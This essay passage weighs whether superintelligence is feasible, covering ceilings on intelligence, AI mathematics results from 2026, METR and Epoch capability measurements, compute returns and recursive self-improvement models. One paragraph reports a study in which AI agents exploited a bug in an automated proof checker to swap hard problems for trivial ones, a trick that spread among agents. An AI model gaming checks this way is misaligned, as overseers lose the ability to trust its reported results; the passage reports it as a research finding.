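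So Kelly needs his further claim that engineering always involves trade-offs, and that a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. He points out that machines as a class outdo humans at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. This is a better objection, but it applies most clearly when resources are fixed, as they are for a brain that has to fit inside a skull. Programs are much easier to combine than physical machines such as a bulldozer and a sewing machine. A data centre can hold one program for chemistry, another for law and a third that decides which of them to call, and anyone who deals with the data centre deals with all three.

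Kelly also notes that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity appear to have limits, and asks what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence isn't us. But a finite limit can still be very far away. The speed of light is finite, yet it is far beyond the speed of any human runner. Humans could be at the maximum of every dimension of intelligence only if evolution had found the best possible design within the constraints of a primate body, and no design free of those constraints could do better.

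Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also doubt that intelligence can be placed on a single scale. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society roughly as earlier general technologies did, slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They also argue, without relying on any definition of "intelligence", that chance limits how well anyone can do at many real tasks and that skilled humans may already be close to that limit.

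The arithmetic of forecasting shows how this works. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster says f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

If events have a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% gets an average Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better. A perfect forecaster, who says 70%, gets 0.21. No amount of intelligence can remove that remaining error, because it comes from chance.

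But the 70% may reflect what the forecaster doesn't know. If better data and models could split those events into two groups, two-thirds with a 95% chance and one-third with a 20% chance, the expected score would fall to 0.085, and part of what looked like luck would turn out to be ignorance. Some ignorance will always remain, because nobody can measure the world with perfect precision and small errors grow, but we can't tell how much from human performance alone.

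The argument also applies to some kinds of work much better than others. Whether a proof is valid or a piece of software has a security hole does not depend on chance. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about elections and wars, a machine might be no better than a good analyst at predicting them and still be vastly superior at engineering. Enough exceptions like forecasting would make the claim about "nearly all cognitive work" false. They would weaken Dung's version of the argument less, because it might require superiority in only a few domains that confer power.

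### Problems too hard for any mind

Some problems are hard for every possible computer, including a superintelligent one. Playing provably perfect chess would mean searching a tree of positions far too large for any machine. Mathematicians have also proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

Impossibility results about computation apply to humans as well as machines, so they are weak evidence for a ceiling near the human level. Most of them concern the worst case or the exact answer. Chess programs can't play perfectly either, but they easily beat the world champion because good approximations take only a tiny fraction of the computation. To show that humans are near the top, a sceptic would need to find important problems on which machines can't reach even a decent approximation but human approximations are already about as good as possible.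 Genewein and colleagues say that theory has little to offer here. For many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be may be to find it and run it. This also counts against confident optimists, since nobody can promise that a superintelligence would cure ageing.

Even supposed barriers to superintelligence can be called into question. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the conjecture that the number of steps needed to solve a certain standard logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company released the output so that experts could begin to work out what it means, and Genewein and colleagues still list it as a candidate refutation. Even a correct refutation needn't make the puzzle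 practical to solve. If the best method took 2^(n / log₂ n) steps for n variables, the growth would be slower than exponential, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need over 200,000 years for 1,024 variables.

### Where a ceiling might lie

Ord lists several places to look for a ceiling: intelligence itself, resources, hardware, the algorithmic paradigm and training data. A ceiling matters to the Feasibility premise only if it lies below superintelligence and stays there.

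The limits on intelligence almost certainly lie above the human level. Physics limits how fast signals travel and how much information fits in a given space, and it sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but the brain is nowhere near these bounds. Some other limits affect the speed of progress more than the level of intelligence that can be reached. For example, a drug trial takes as long as the patients' bodies take to respond, however clever the person or machine that designed it.

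It is less certain that we will have enough resources. If each step up requires many times the electricity and money of the last, humanity might run out of both before it reaches superintelligence. The human brain offers some reassurance, since it does everything a human can do on about 20 watts, so human-level thought can't inherently require huge amounts of power. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. This makes it cheaper to run existing abilities in large numbers, but we can't directly infer from it whether money can buy better ones.

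Hardware could limit progress even with unlimited money. As models grow, chips spend more time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so adding chips helps less and less. Kelly, more radically, expects silicon to be bad at human-like thought at a useful speed, because the theory that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other ignores time and memory. This might well be true of a detailed simulation of a brain, but it applies less to systems that reach the same results by different means, which Kelly himself expects.

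If AI progress stops short of superintelligence, the most likely cause is a limit of the current algorithmic paradigm. Today's models stop updating their internal settings once training ends. They can use notes and the information they are given, but they don't keep getting better at a job as a new employee does. Genewein and colleagues call this weakness in *continual learning* a clear practical limit, along with weaknesses in very long tasks and robust planning. They also report fairly broad agreement that the current paradigm needs additions to reach even human-level general intelligence.

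They also describe a deeper possible problem, the *abstraction barrier*. A modern model trained on as much text as today's, but limited to what scientists knew before Newton, seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. On this view, current systems are very good at recombining concepts that humans worked out through centuries of contact with the physical world, but can't form fundamentally new ones. The thought experiment is suggestive, but nobody has run it at that scale, and no individual human got from pre-Newtonian physics to relativity either. Proving the barrier real would rule out one way of building superintelligence. Researchers could spend decades looking for another, which matters greatly for when superintelligence could be built but rather little for whether it can be.

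Finally, training data could hold systems near the human level, because a model that learns by imitating people has only human examples to learn from. High-quality text may run out this decade, and models trained naively on their own output tend to get worse. Simulations and practice can get around these limits, provided there is a way to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go for this, and a model that learns mathematics can use a proof checker.

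### The mathematics of autumn 2026

By late 2026, AI had arguably passed the best humans at mathematics. In September, Epoch AI declared that the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult problems, was saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best systems. The more striking results were on questions that, unlike benchmark problems, nobody had answered before.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* report that several more announcements followed and that their standing varies considerably.

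| Claim | Announced | Standing in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A smooth fluid pushed by an outside force can reach infinite speed in finite time (Navier–Stokes) | 8 September, OpenAI | The Clay institute calls the problem "apparently" settled and is taking its time over a review |
| Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound | 26 October, OpenAI | A committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, accepts it; the other half of the prize problem remains open |
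| The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, is true | 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with its model Claude | Independent experts have certified the computer-checked proof; no person has read all of it |
| A fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force | 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | Nobody outside can fully check it until they release a missing data file |

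OpenAI also published 722 manuscripts in October, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. It's hard to conclude much from the number alone. Mathematicians have complained that AI companies are flooding the field with papers that humans can barely follow, and a Lean check only verifies the exact statement that someone typed in. In the Navier–Stokes case, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

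The Riemann proof, which runs to 17 million lines, has undergone much more checking. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes four checks. The formal statement of the hypothesis comes from Lean's standard library, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the one in the library. Several independent programs then verified the logic, using an inert copy so that no hidden code could interfere. Rubinstein's own check, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

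It would take an extraordinary coincidence of bugs for this proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to be wrong, but it is less clear whether the proof shows ability beyond any human's. Levent Alpöge, an expert, worked with Claude throughout, although he wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI. If his proof holds up, a human was able to solve the problem without AI.

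Some of the success may come from the quantity of work. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes at once and found the solution after 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is 880,000 hours, or about a century of work without sleep. The Yang–Mills proof extends methods the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He guesses that a solution to the open half of the problem, which has no such groundwork, is still far off. These cases support the argument from copying more than the idea of a mind with deeper insight than ours.

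The Riemann proof might be different. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said in March that people prize the problem because solving it would probably require a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. If the proof contains such an idea, that would count heavily against the abstraction barrier, but so far nobody can tell whether it does. Rubinstein's human-readable guide, itself written with AI help, still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Human experts have already unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

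### From checkable work to everything else

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called the Riemann hypothesis the obvious early warning for dangerously advanced AI. But *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability behind such proofs may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could settle the hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Much of the difference between proving theorems and planning weddings is in how easily the results can be checked. A proof checker can grade a million attempts overnight, but nobody can hold a million weddings, and the people involved may disagree about which one went well. Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the *evaluation problem*. To train a system past the human level, its developers quickly need a great deal of feedback that distinguishes better results from worse ones even when no human can.

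Automated checking can fail even in mathematics. In one study, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automated checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some of the other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Training that rewarded such proofs would have made the agents better at cheating. In business strategy or diplomacy, where no checker exists, a mistake of this kind could go unnoticed for years.

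Continual learning and *sample efficiency*, how much a learner gets from each example, matter for the same reason. AlphaGo Zero needed only three days of training, but in that time it played far more games than a person could in a lifetime. A surgeon or a diplomat gets a few thousand cases in a career, and often learns a good deal from a single case that goes badly. Systems that need enormous numbers of trials will do best where trials are quick and easy to run, which pushes AI toward the uneven mix of abilities that Kelly predicted.

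This could change in two main ways. Developers could use simulators, automated tests and AI judges to keep widening the range of work that machines can check, until little of importance lies outside it. Or somebody could find a method that learns from scarce and messy experience about as well as people do. Human brains already learn this way, so it is physically possible, and few critics besides Kelly argue that machines could never do it. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether skill in checkable work will carry over to other work, or whether broad superiority requires an invention whose timing nobody can predict.

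## What do the measurements of AI progress show?

By the main public measures, AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024 than before, and no slowdown had appeared by late November 2026. Computing power and spending grew steeply over the same years, so we can't infer from the trend alone what would happen if they stopped growing. The measures also rely mostly on tasks that a computer can score. Internal records from two AI companies show that AI performs much worse on the companies' own research work.

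### How fast METR's horizons have doubled

METR's time horizons come from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts to get each task's length. An AI agent then tries every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results and calculates the horizon from it.

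In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated the trend again.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The new estimate for the whole period still uses old results for models from before 2023.)

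Growth looks faster in the later periods with either set of tasks, but how much faster depends on the tasks. Switching to the new set lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4, from 2023, by 35% and 57%, and raised that of GPT-5, from 2025, by 55%, which made growth between them look faster. Only 11 of the models that METR tested on the new tasks set a record when they came out, so the 17-fold figure is based on very few data points. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's chart shows a doubling every four months, which would mean eightfold growth a year.

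The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of handling the uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

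Such errors don't change the trend because they multiply every human time by the same factor. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles too, and the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the trend. For example, METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

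*WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a doubling time similar to METR's, 4.8 months, on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but it puts GPT-5 at 14.5 hours, about four times METR's 214 minutes. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, again with different task lengths. The finding that task length doubles every few months therefore holds more widely than any specific number of hours, which needs to be reported with the kind of task it describes.

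In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, and the correction lowered them by up to 20%. The January figures above predate this correction. At a doubling every four months, a 20% cut equals five or six weeks of progress, so it makes little difference to the trend. A shortage of difficult tasks is a more serious problem. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, testers need enough tasks that the model fails, and METR was running out of them. In January it had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed people on just five of those, and the times for the rest were estimates.

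On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*, that public models were quickly gaining skills useful for AI research and that those skills were becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding.

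### A record on the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such ceiling. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is defined as 150, so the record rose by 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year. The trend since late 2024 had been 14 or 15 points a year.

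It is too early to call this an acceleration. A rate calculated between two models depends heavily on which two we choose, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is a single data point, though it is above what the trend before Astra would have predicted. The same question came up in the spring about Mythos. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the index. When outsiders converted the result to Epoch AI's scale, it was roughly on trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run that the company couldn't repeat at the same pace.

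Todd also said that a horizon of 6 hours at 80% success for Mythos would indicate an acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that Mythos reached about 4 hours on METR's chart. That is below Todd's figure, but about four times the 1 hour he gives for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

Epoch AI has changed the statistical method behind its capabilities index (ECI) so that it can report how likely one model is to be better than another. It gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. But Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the S-shaped curve behind the index never quite reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability unless someone replaces it with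 a slightly lower number. The choice of number matters because the index depends on the logarithm of the odds of success, which are 99 to 1 at 99% and 999 to 1 at 99.9%. As models reach 100% on more benchmarks, more of their scores depend on this choice.

### What another step costs

Many sceptics accept that AI is improving but argue that each gain costs the industry more than the last. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes this argument by comparing spending with benchmark gains. Annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same years, the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points to 3.6. Spending per point gained therefore rose from about $3 billion to $69 billion, a 21-fold increase.

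Most of that increase may come from the test itself, because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100% and gains must shrink as models approach that limit. Suppose the early gain took models from 44% to 60.1% and the late one from 88% to 91.6%. The late gain is 22% as large as the early one in percentage points, but about 60% as large on the log-odds scale that the Epoch index uses. On that scale, the cost per unit of gain rises about eightfold instead of 21-fold, so returns still diminish, but much less. The spending figures also cover a whole industry, most of which was not trying to improve its MMLU score.

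El Louadi's other chart, which shows the error of AI models falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025, has a worse problem. He calculated the line from the growth in computing power and a standard formula that predicts error from compute. The chart shows no sudden bend of the kind that an intelligence explosion would produce, but a line calculated this way would stay smooth even if real models had suddenly improved.

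The growth in compute is well documented. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Measured against the Epoch index, these figures do show diminishing returns. The index rises about 14 points a year, but each year's gain comes with 2.5 times as much new capacity as the previous year's. If we instead measure progress in hours of METR's horizon, using the rough conversion between the two, the yearly gain grows sevenfold while new capacity grows 2.5-fold, so each added hour comes with about a third as much new capacity as it did a year earlier. Neither ratio shows how much capacity progress actually requires, because much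 of the capacity serves customers rather than improving models. Whether returns are diminishing or increasing therefore depends on the scale used to measure progress, as does whether the trend looks linear or exponential.

The cost of *using* a given ability has been falling fast. Genewein and colleagues estimated that it falls at least fourfold a year. Todd put the cost of an hour-long coding task at about $0.30 for AI in the spring, compared with $30 for a person. METR now tracks cost too, using an "expenditure horizon". According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, this concerns the point at which AI agents become more expensive than humans.

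### If the inputs stop growing so fast

The sceptics' best argument, which doesn't depend on MMLU, is that if capability rises with the logarithm of resources, progress must slow when those resources grow more slowly. How much it would slow depends on how much of the progress comes from better methods.

Suppose that compute grows 2.5-fold a year, that better methods make each unit of compute four times as effective each year, and that capability follows the logarithm of the product. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year. If the supply of compute stopped growing while methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow fourfold a year, and capability would rise at log 4 / log 10, or about 60%, of its former speed. On the Epoch index, 14 points a year would become about 8.4, and a climb of 42 points would take five years instead of three. That slowdown is modest, but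 it would be much more severe if researchers could find better methods only by running ever larger experiments, because methods would then stop improving too.

*METR Time Horizons* offers a more specific reason to expect slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Companies could increase it cheaply when it took up a tiny share of the training budget. Using ten times as much reinforcement learning adds 9% to the total budget if it starts at 1%, but 450% if it starts at half. On this account, the fast trend since 2024 includes a one-time boost that developers have been using up.

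This would explain why METR's horizons and the Epoch index both began to rise faster at about the time that growth in new capacity fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year. That timing is awkward for anyone who ties progress closely to total compute. Either a new source of gains that needs little compute or a general improvement in methods with much further to go could produce this pattern, but only the first would give reason to expect a slowdown soon.

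By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This supports optimism about continued growth, because the companies can spend much more on computing power. But the price of renting AI chips, which had historically fallen by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months around the start of 2026. The increase suggests that buyers want more chips than suppliers can deliver, so companies can't convert revenue into computing power as easily as before.

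Analysts also disagree about whether inputs explain the latest speed-up. According to Naam's summary of their analysis, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's review of Anthropic ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause at that company.

### "Every exponential becomes an S-curve"

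Nothing grows exponentially forever. An epidemic spreads faster and faster until it runs out of people to infect, and the curve of total cases levels off into an S shape, called a sigmoid or logistic curve. Sceptics often say that AI progress will level off in the same way.

Scott Alexander accepts this in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), but replies that it doesn't tell us when the curve will flatten. He collects cases in which forecasters expected a curve to flatten at about the time they made their forecast. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and the rates kept falling. Forecasters made much the same mistake with solar power. His main example is a team from the Wharton business school that fitted curves to METR's data in early 2026 and predicted that horizons would soon level off, but the next model released was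 far above their curve.

The mathematics explains why such fits go wrong. A logistic curve with ceiling L has the form

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where k is the early growth rate and m is the time at which it reaches half its ceiling. Long before m, this is almost identical to L × e^(k(t − m)), a pure exponential. A higher ceiling with a later midpoint produces the same early curve, so early data can't distinguish the two. In fact, a logistic curve at 10% of its ceiling lies exactly 10% below the exponential it started out as, and at 50% it lies 50% below. Compare that with the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper end was 2.3 times the central estimate. A ceiling only one doubling away could hide inside the error bars for a single model. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting logistic curves: it has seen no sign of slowing, and without one, tiny changes in the data produce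 wildly different ceilings.

METR's data contain no evidence of a ceiling, but they would look much the same if there were one a few doublings away. For that reason, Alexander prefers to understand the process behind a trend. An engineer, for example, could have worked out that ramjet aircraft would top out at about 3,500 km/h. When we don't understand the process, he recommends *Lindy's law*, which says that a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a chance of T / (T + x) of lasting at least x more. He dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes T seven years, so the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

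I find the direction of this argument convincing, but not the number. Alexander applies the law to the time since a trend last changed shape, which for AI progress was in 2024, according to the measurements above. That makes T two and a half years and the chance of another change within two years 44%. That change could also be a speed-up, as it was in 2024.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. On 14 January, a METR researcher made predictions for the whole of 2026, and a month later found the ones about software engineering much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*). By contrast, the *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had AI carrying out, by about now, software tasks that take people months. Naam argues that this is more than 100 times what AI does in real research.

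### Benchmark tasks and real work

On tasks about as long as its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each task. A 50% success rate would be too low for most jobs, and horizons are much shorter when the required rate is higher. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 14 hours at 50% and 1 hour at 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require far more tasks, with almost no flaws in them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%.

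The tasks are also cleaner than most work, with full instructions and a clear criterion of success that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the overall quality of the result instead of running an automatic test. The people METR timed were also new to each task. Someone who already knows the project could be up to ten times faster, so a "two-hour task" might take them a quarter of an hour.

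Naam argues against the METR chart using records from inside AI companies. He calculates that AI agents reach 80% success on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from the Epoch index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If real work followed the benchmark trend with a delay, a 33-fold gap would be only five doublings, or about 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because the task length at which agents reach 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

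OpenAI's *Research acceleration* sounds much more upbeat, estimating that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Both accounts can be right. In METR's formula, the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time a task doubles in length, so two success rates are enough to sketch a curve for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
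|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October figures follow from taking 2.8 hours as the middle of the shorter band. The log-odds of success are −0.16 in that band and −0.62 in the longer one, so they fall by 0.46 per doubling of task length. Even odds therefore lie about a third of a doubling below 2.8 hours. An 80% success rate requires log-odds of 1.39, which lie nearly three and a half doublings below 2.8 hours.

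By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The calculation is rough, because two points always fit a curve perfectly and the 80% figures lie well outside the bands used to produce them. But it comes close to Naam's estimate, and it conflicts with METR's expectation that horizons at higher reliability will follow a similar trend. Agents at OpenAI seem to be getting better at long tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones. One possible reason is that some requests can't be fulfilled. If researchers word 15% of their requests too badly for anyone to fulfil, success can't exceed 85% on tasks of any length. Naam says his conclusions hold under different assumptions about this. Researchers may also assign harder work as the agents improve, in which case the success rates understate progress.

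Performance also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. METR's November update included two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's employees found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Newsroom America quotes Sayash Kapoor, who wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thinks a full understanding will take much more work. These results come from a single date, so they show a weakness but not how fast it is shrinking. It will take a few more rounds of testing to learn whether judgement follows the same exponential as coding.

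## Can AI that does AI research outrun diminishing returns?

AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, progress could accelerate without extra money or staff. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it becomes an intelligence explosion if the acceleration continues. But research also tends to get harder as a field advances, so each round could instead bring a smaller improvement than the last. The outcome depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder, and on how long each round takes.

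### How much does each round add?

Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and could design one better than itself. Ord notes that the argument relies on repeating this step, with each system building the next. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he didn't say how much each machine would improve on the last.

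Chalmers filled that gap in 2010 with his assumption of proportionate gains. Other patterns of gains are possible and lead to very different outcomes. Suppose the original system scores 100 points and its first successor gains 10.

| Gain in each round | Pattern | Total gain after 25 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the current score | Exponential | about 980 points | about 10^43 points |
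| 10 points | Linear | 250 points | 10,000 points |
| 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 … | Logarithmic | 38 points | 75 points |
| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … | Bounded | just under 20 points | just under 20 points |

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated the returns on reinvested thinking as the central question. The AI researcher Toby Walsh objected that a system could keep improving forever without passing some fixed level. Sebastian Benthall argued that a system can improve its predictions only so far by rewriting itself, because it also needs data. We can't tell from Good's argument which row of the table is right, and the table leaves out how long a round takes.

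### The standard model

Many recent attempts to answer the question start from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It gives the speed of technical progress as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

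The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. Two teams may chase the same idea or get in each other's way, so twice as many researchers usually make less than twice the progress. With λ = 0.5, doubling the staff makes research only 1.41 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is easiest to see after we divide both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

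growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β).

If β is 0.5 and the staff stays the same size, each doubling of A takes 41% longer than the one before. Human research fields avoid this slowdown by hiring more and more people.

AI changes the model because the technology itself can do the research. If AI does all of it, the amount of labour is the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

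growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of A now doubles the research labour, which multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, but it also makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the speed by 2^β. If λ is greater than β, growth accelerates even without additional chips. If λ is smaller, growth continues but slows down, and if the two are equal, growth is exponential.

The next table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year.

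| λ − β | Each doubling takes | The tenth doubling takes | A thousandfold gain takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% less time than the last | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 0.1 | 7% less | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 0 | the same time | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.1 | 7% more | 22 months | 14 years |
| −0.5 | 41% more | 23 years | 75 years |

In the equation, A eventually goes to infinity if λ − β is positive, but not if it is negative. Yet the two middle cases, one on each side of zero, reach a thousandfold gain within about six years of each other. So whether λ is greater than β matters less over the next decade than it seems to, unless the difference is large.

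(The notation can confuse readers who compare papers. Some writers use r for the ratio λ/β, while Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but the numbers differ. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the ratio is 5 and the exponent is 1.8.)

Ord credits Davidson and colleagues (2026) with applying this version to AI that does research as well as people do, and notes that Ray Solomonoff did the same in 1985. He points out that the model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and not of intelligence. In one way this makes the model conservative, because AI researchers could also work on making systems smarter. But unlimited efficiency might not produce a system better than people at everything. Ord thinks performance may level off on work that a program can't check, however much computing power is available.

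### Falling research productivity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that intelligence explosions are very unlikely. He is willing to grant that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence that growth will be that fast and will stay that fast.

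He gives world population as an example of how such forecasts fail. It grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and in 1960 a well-known model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad also argues that research resembles fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by US regulators, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. His example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. From 1971 to 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only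 by adding enormous amounts of labour and capital.

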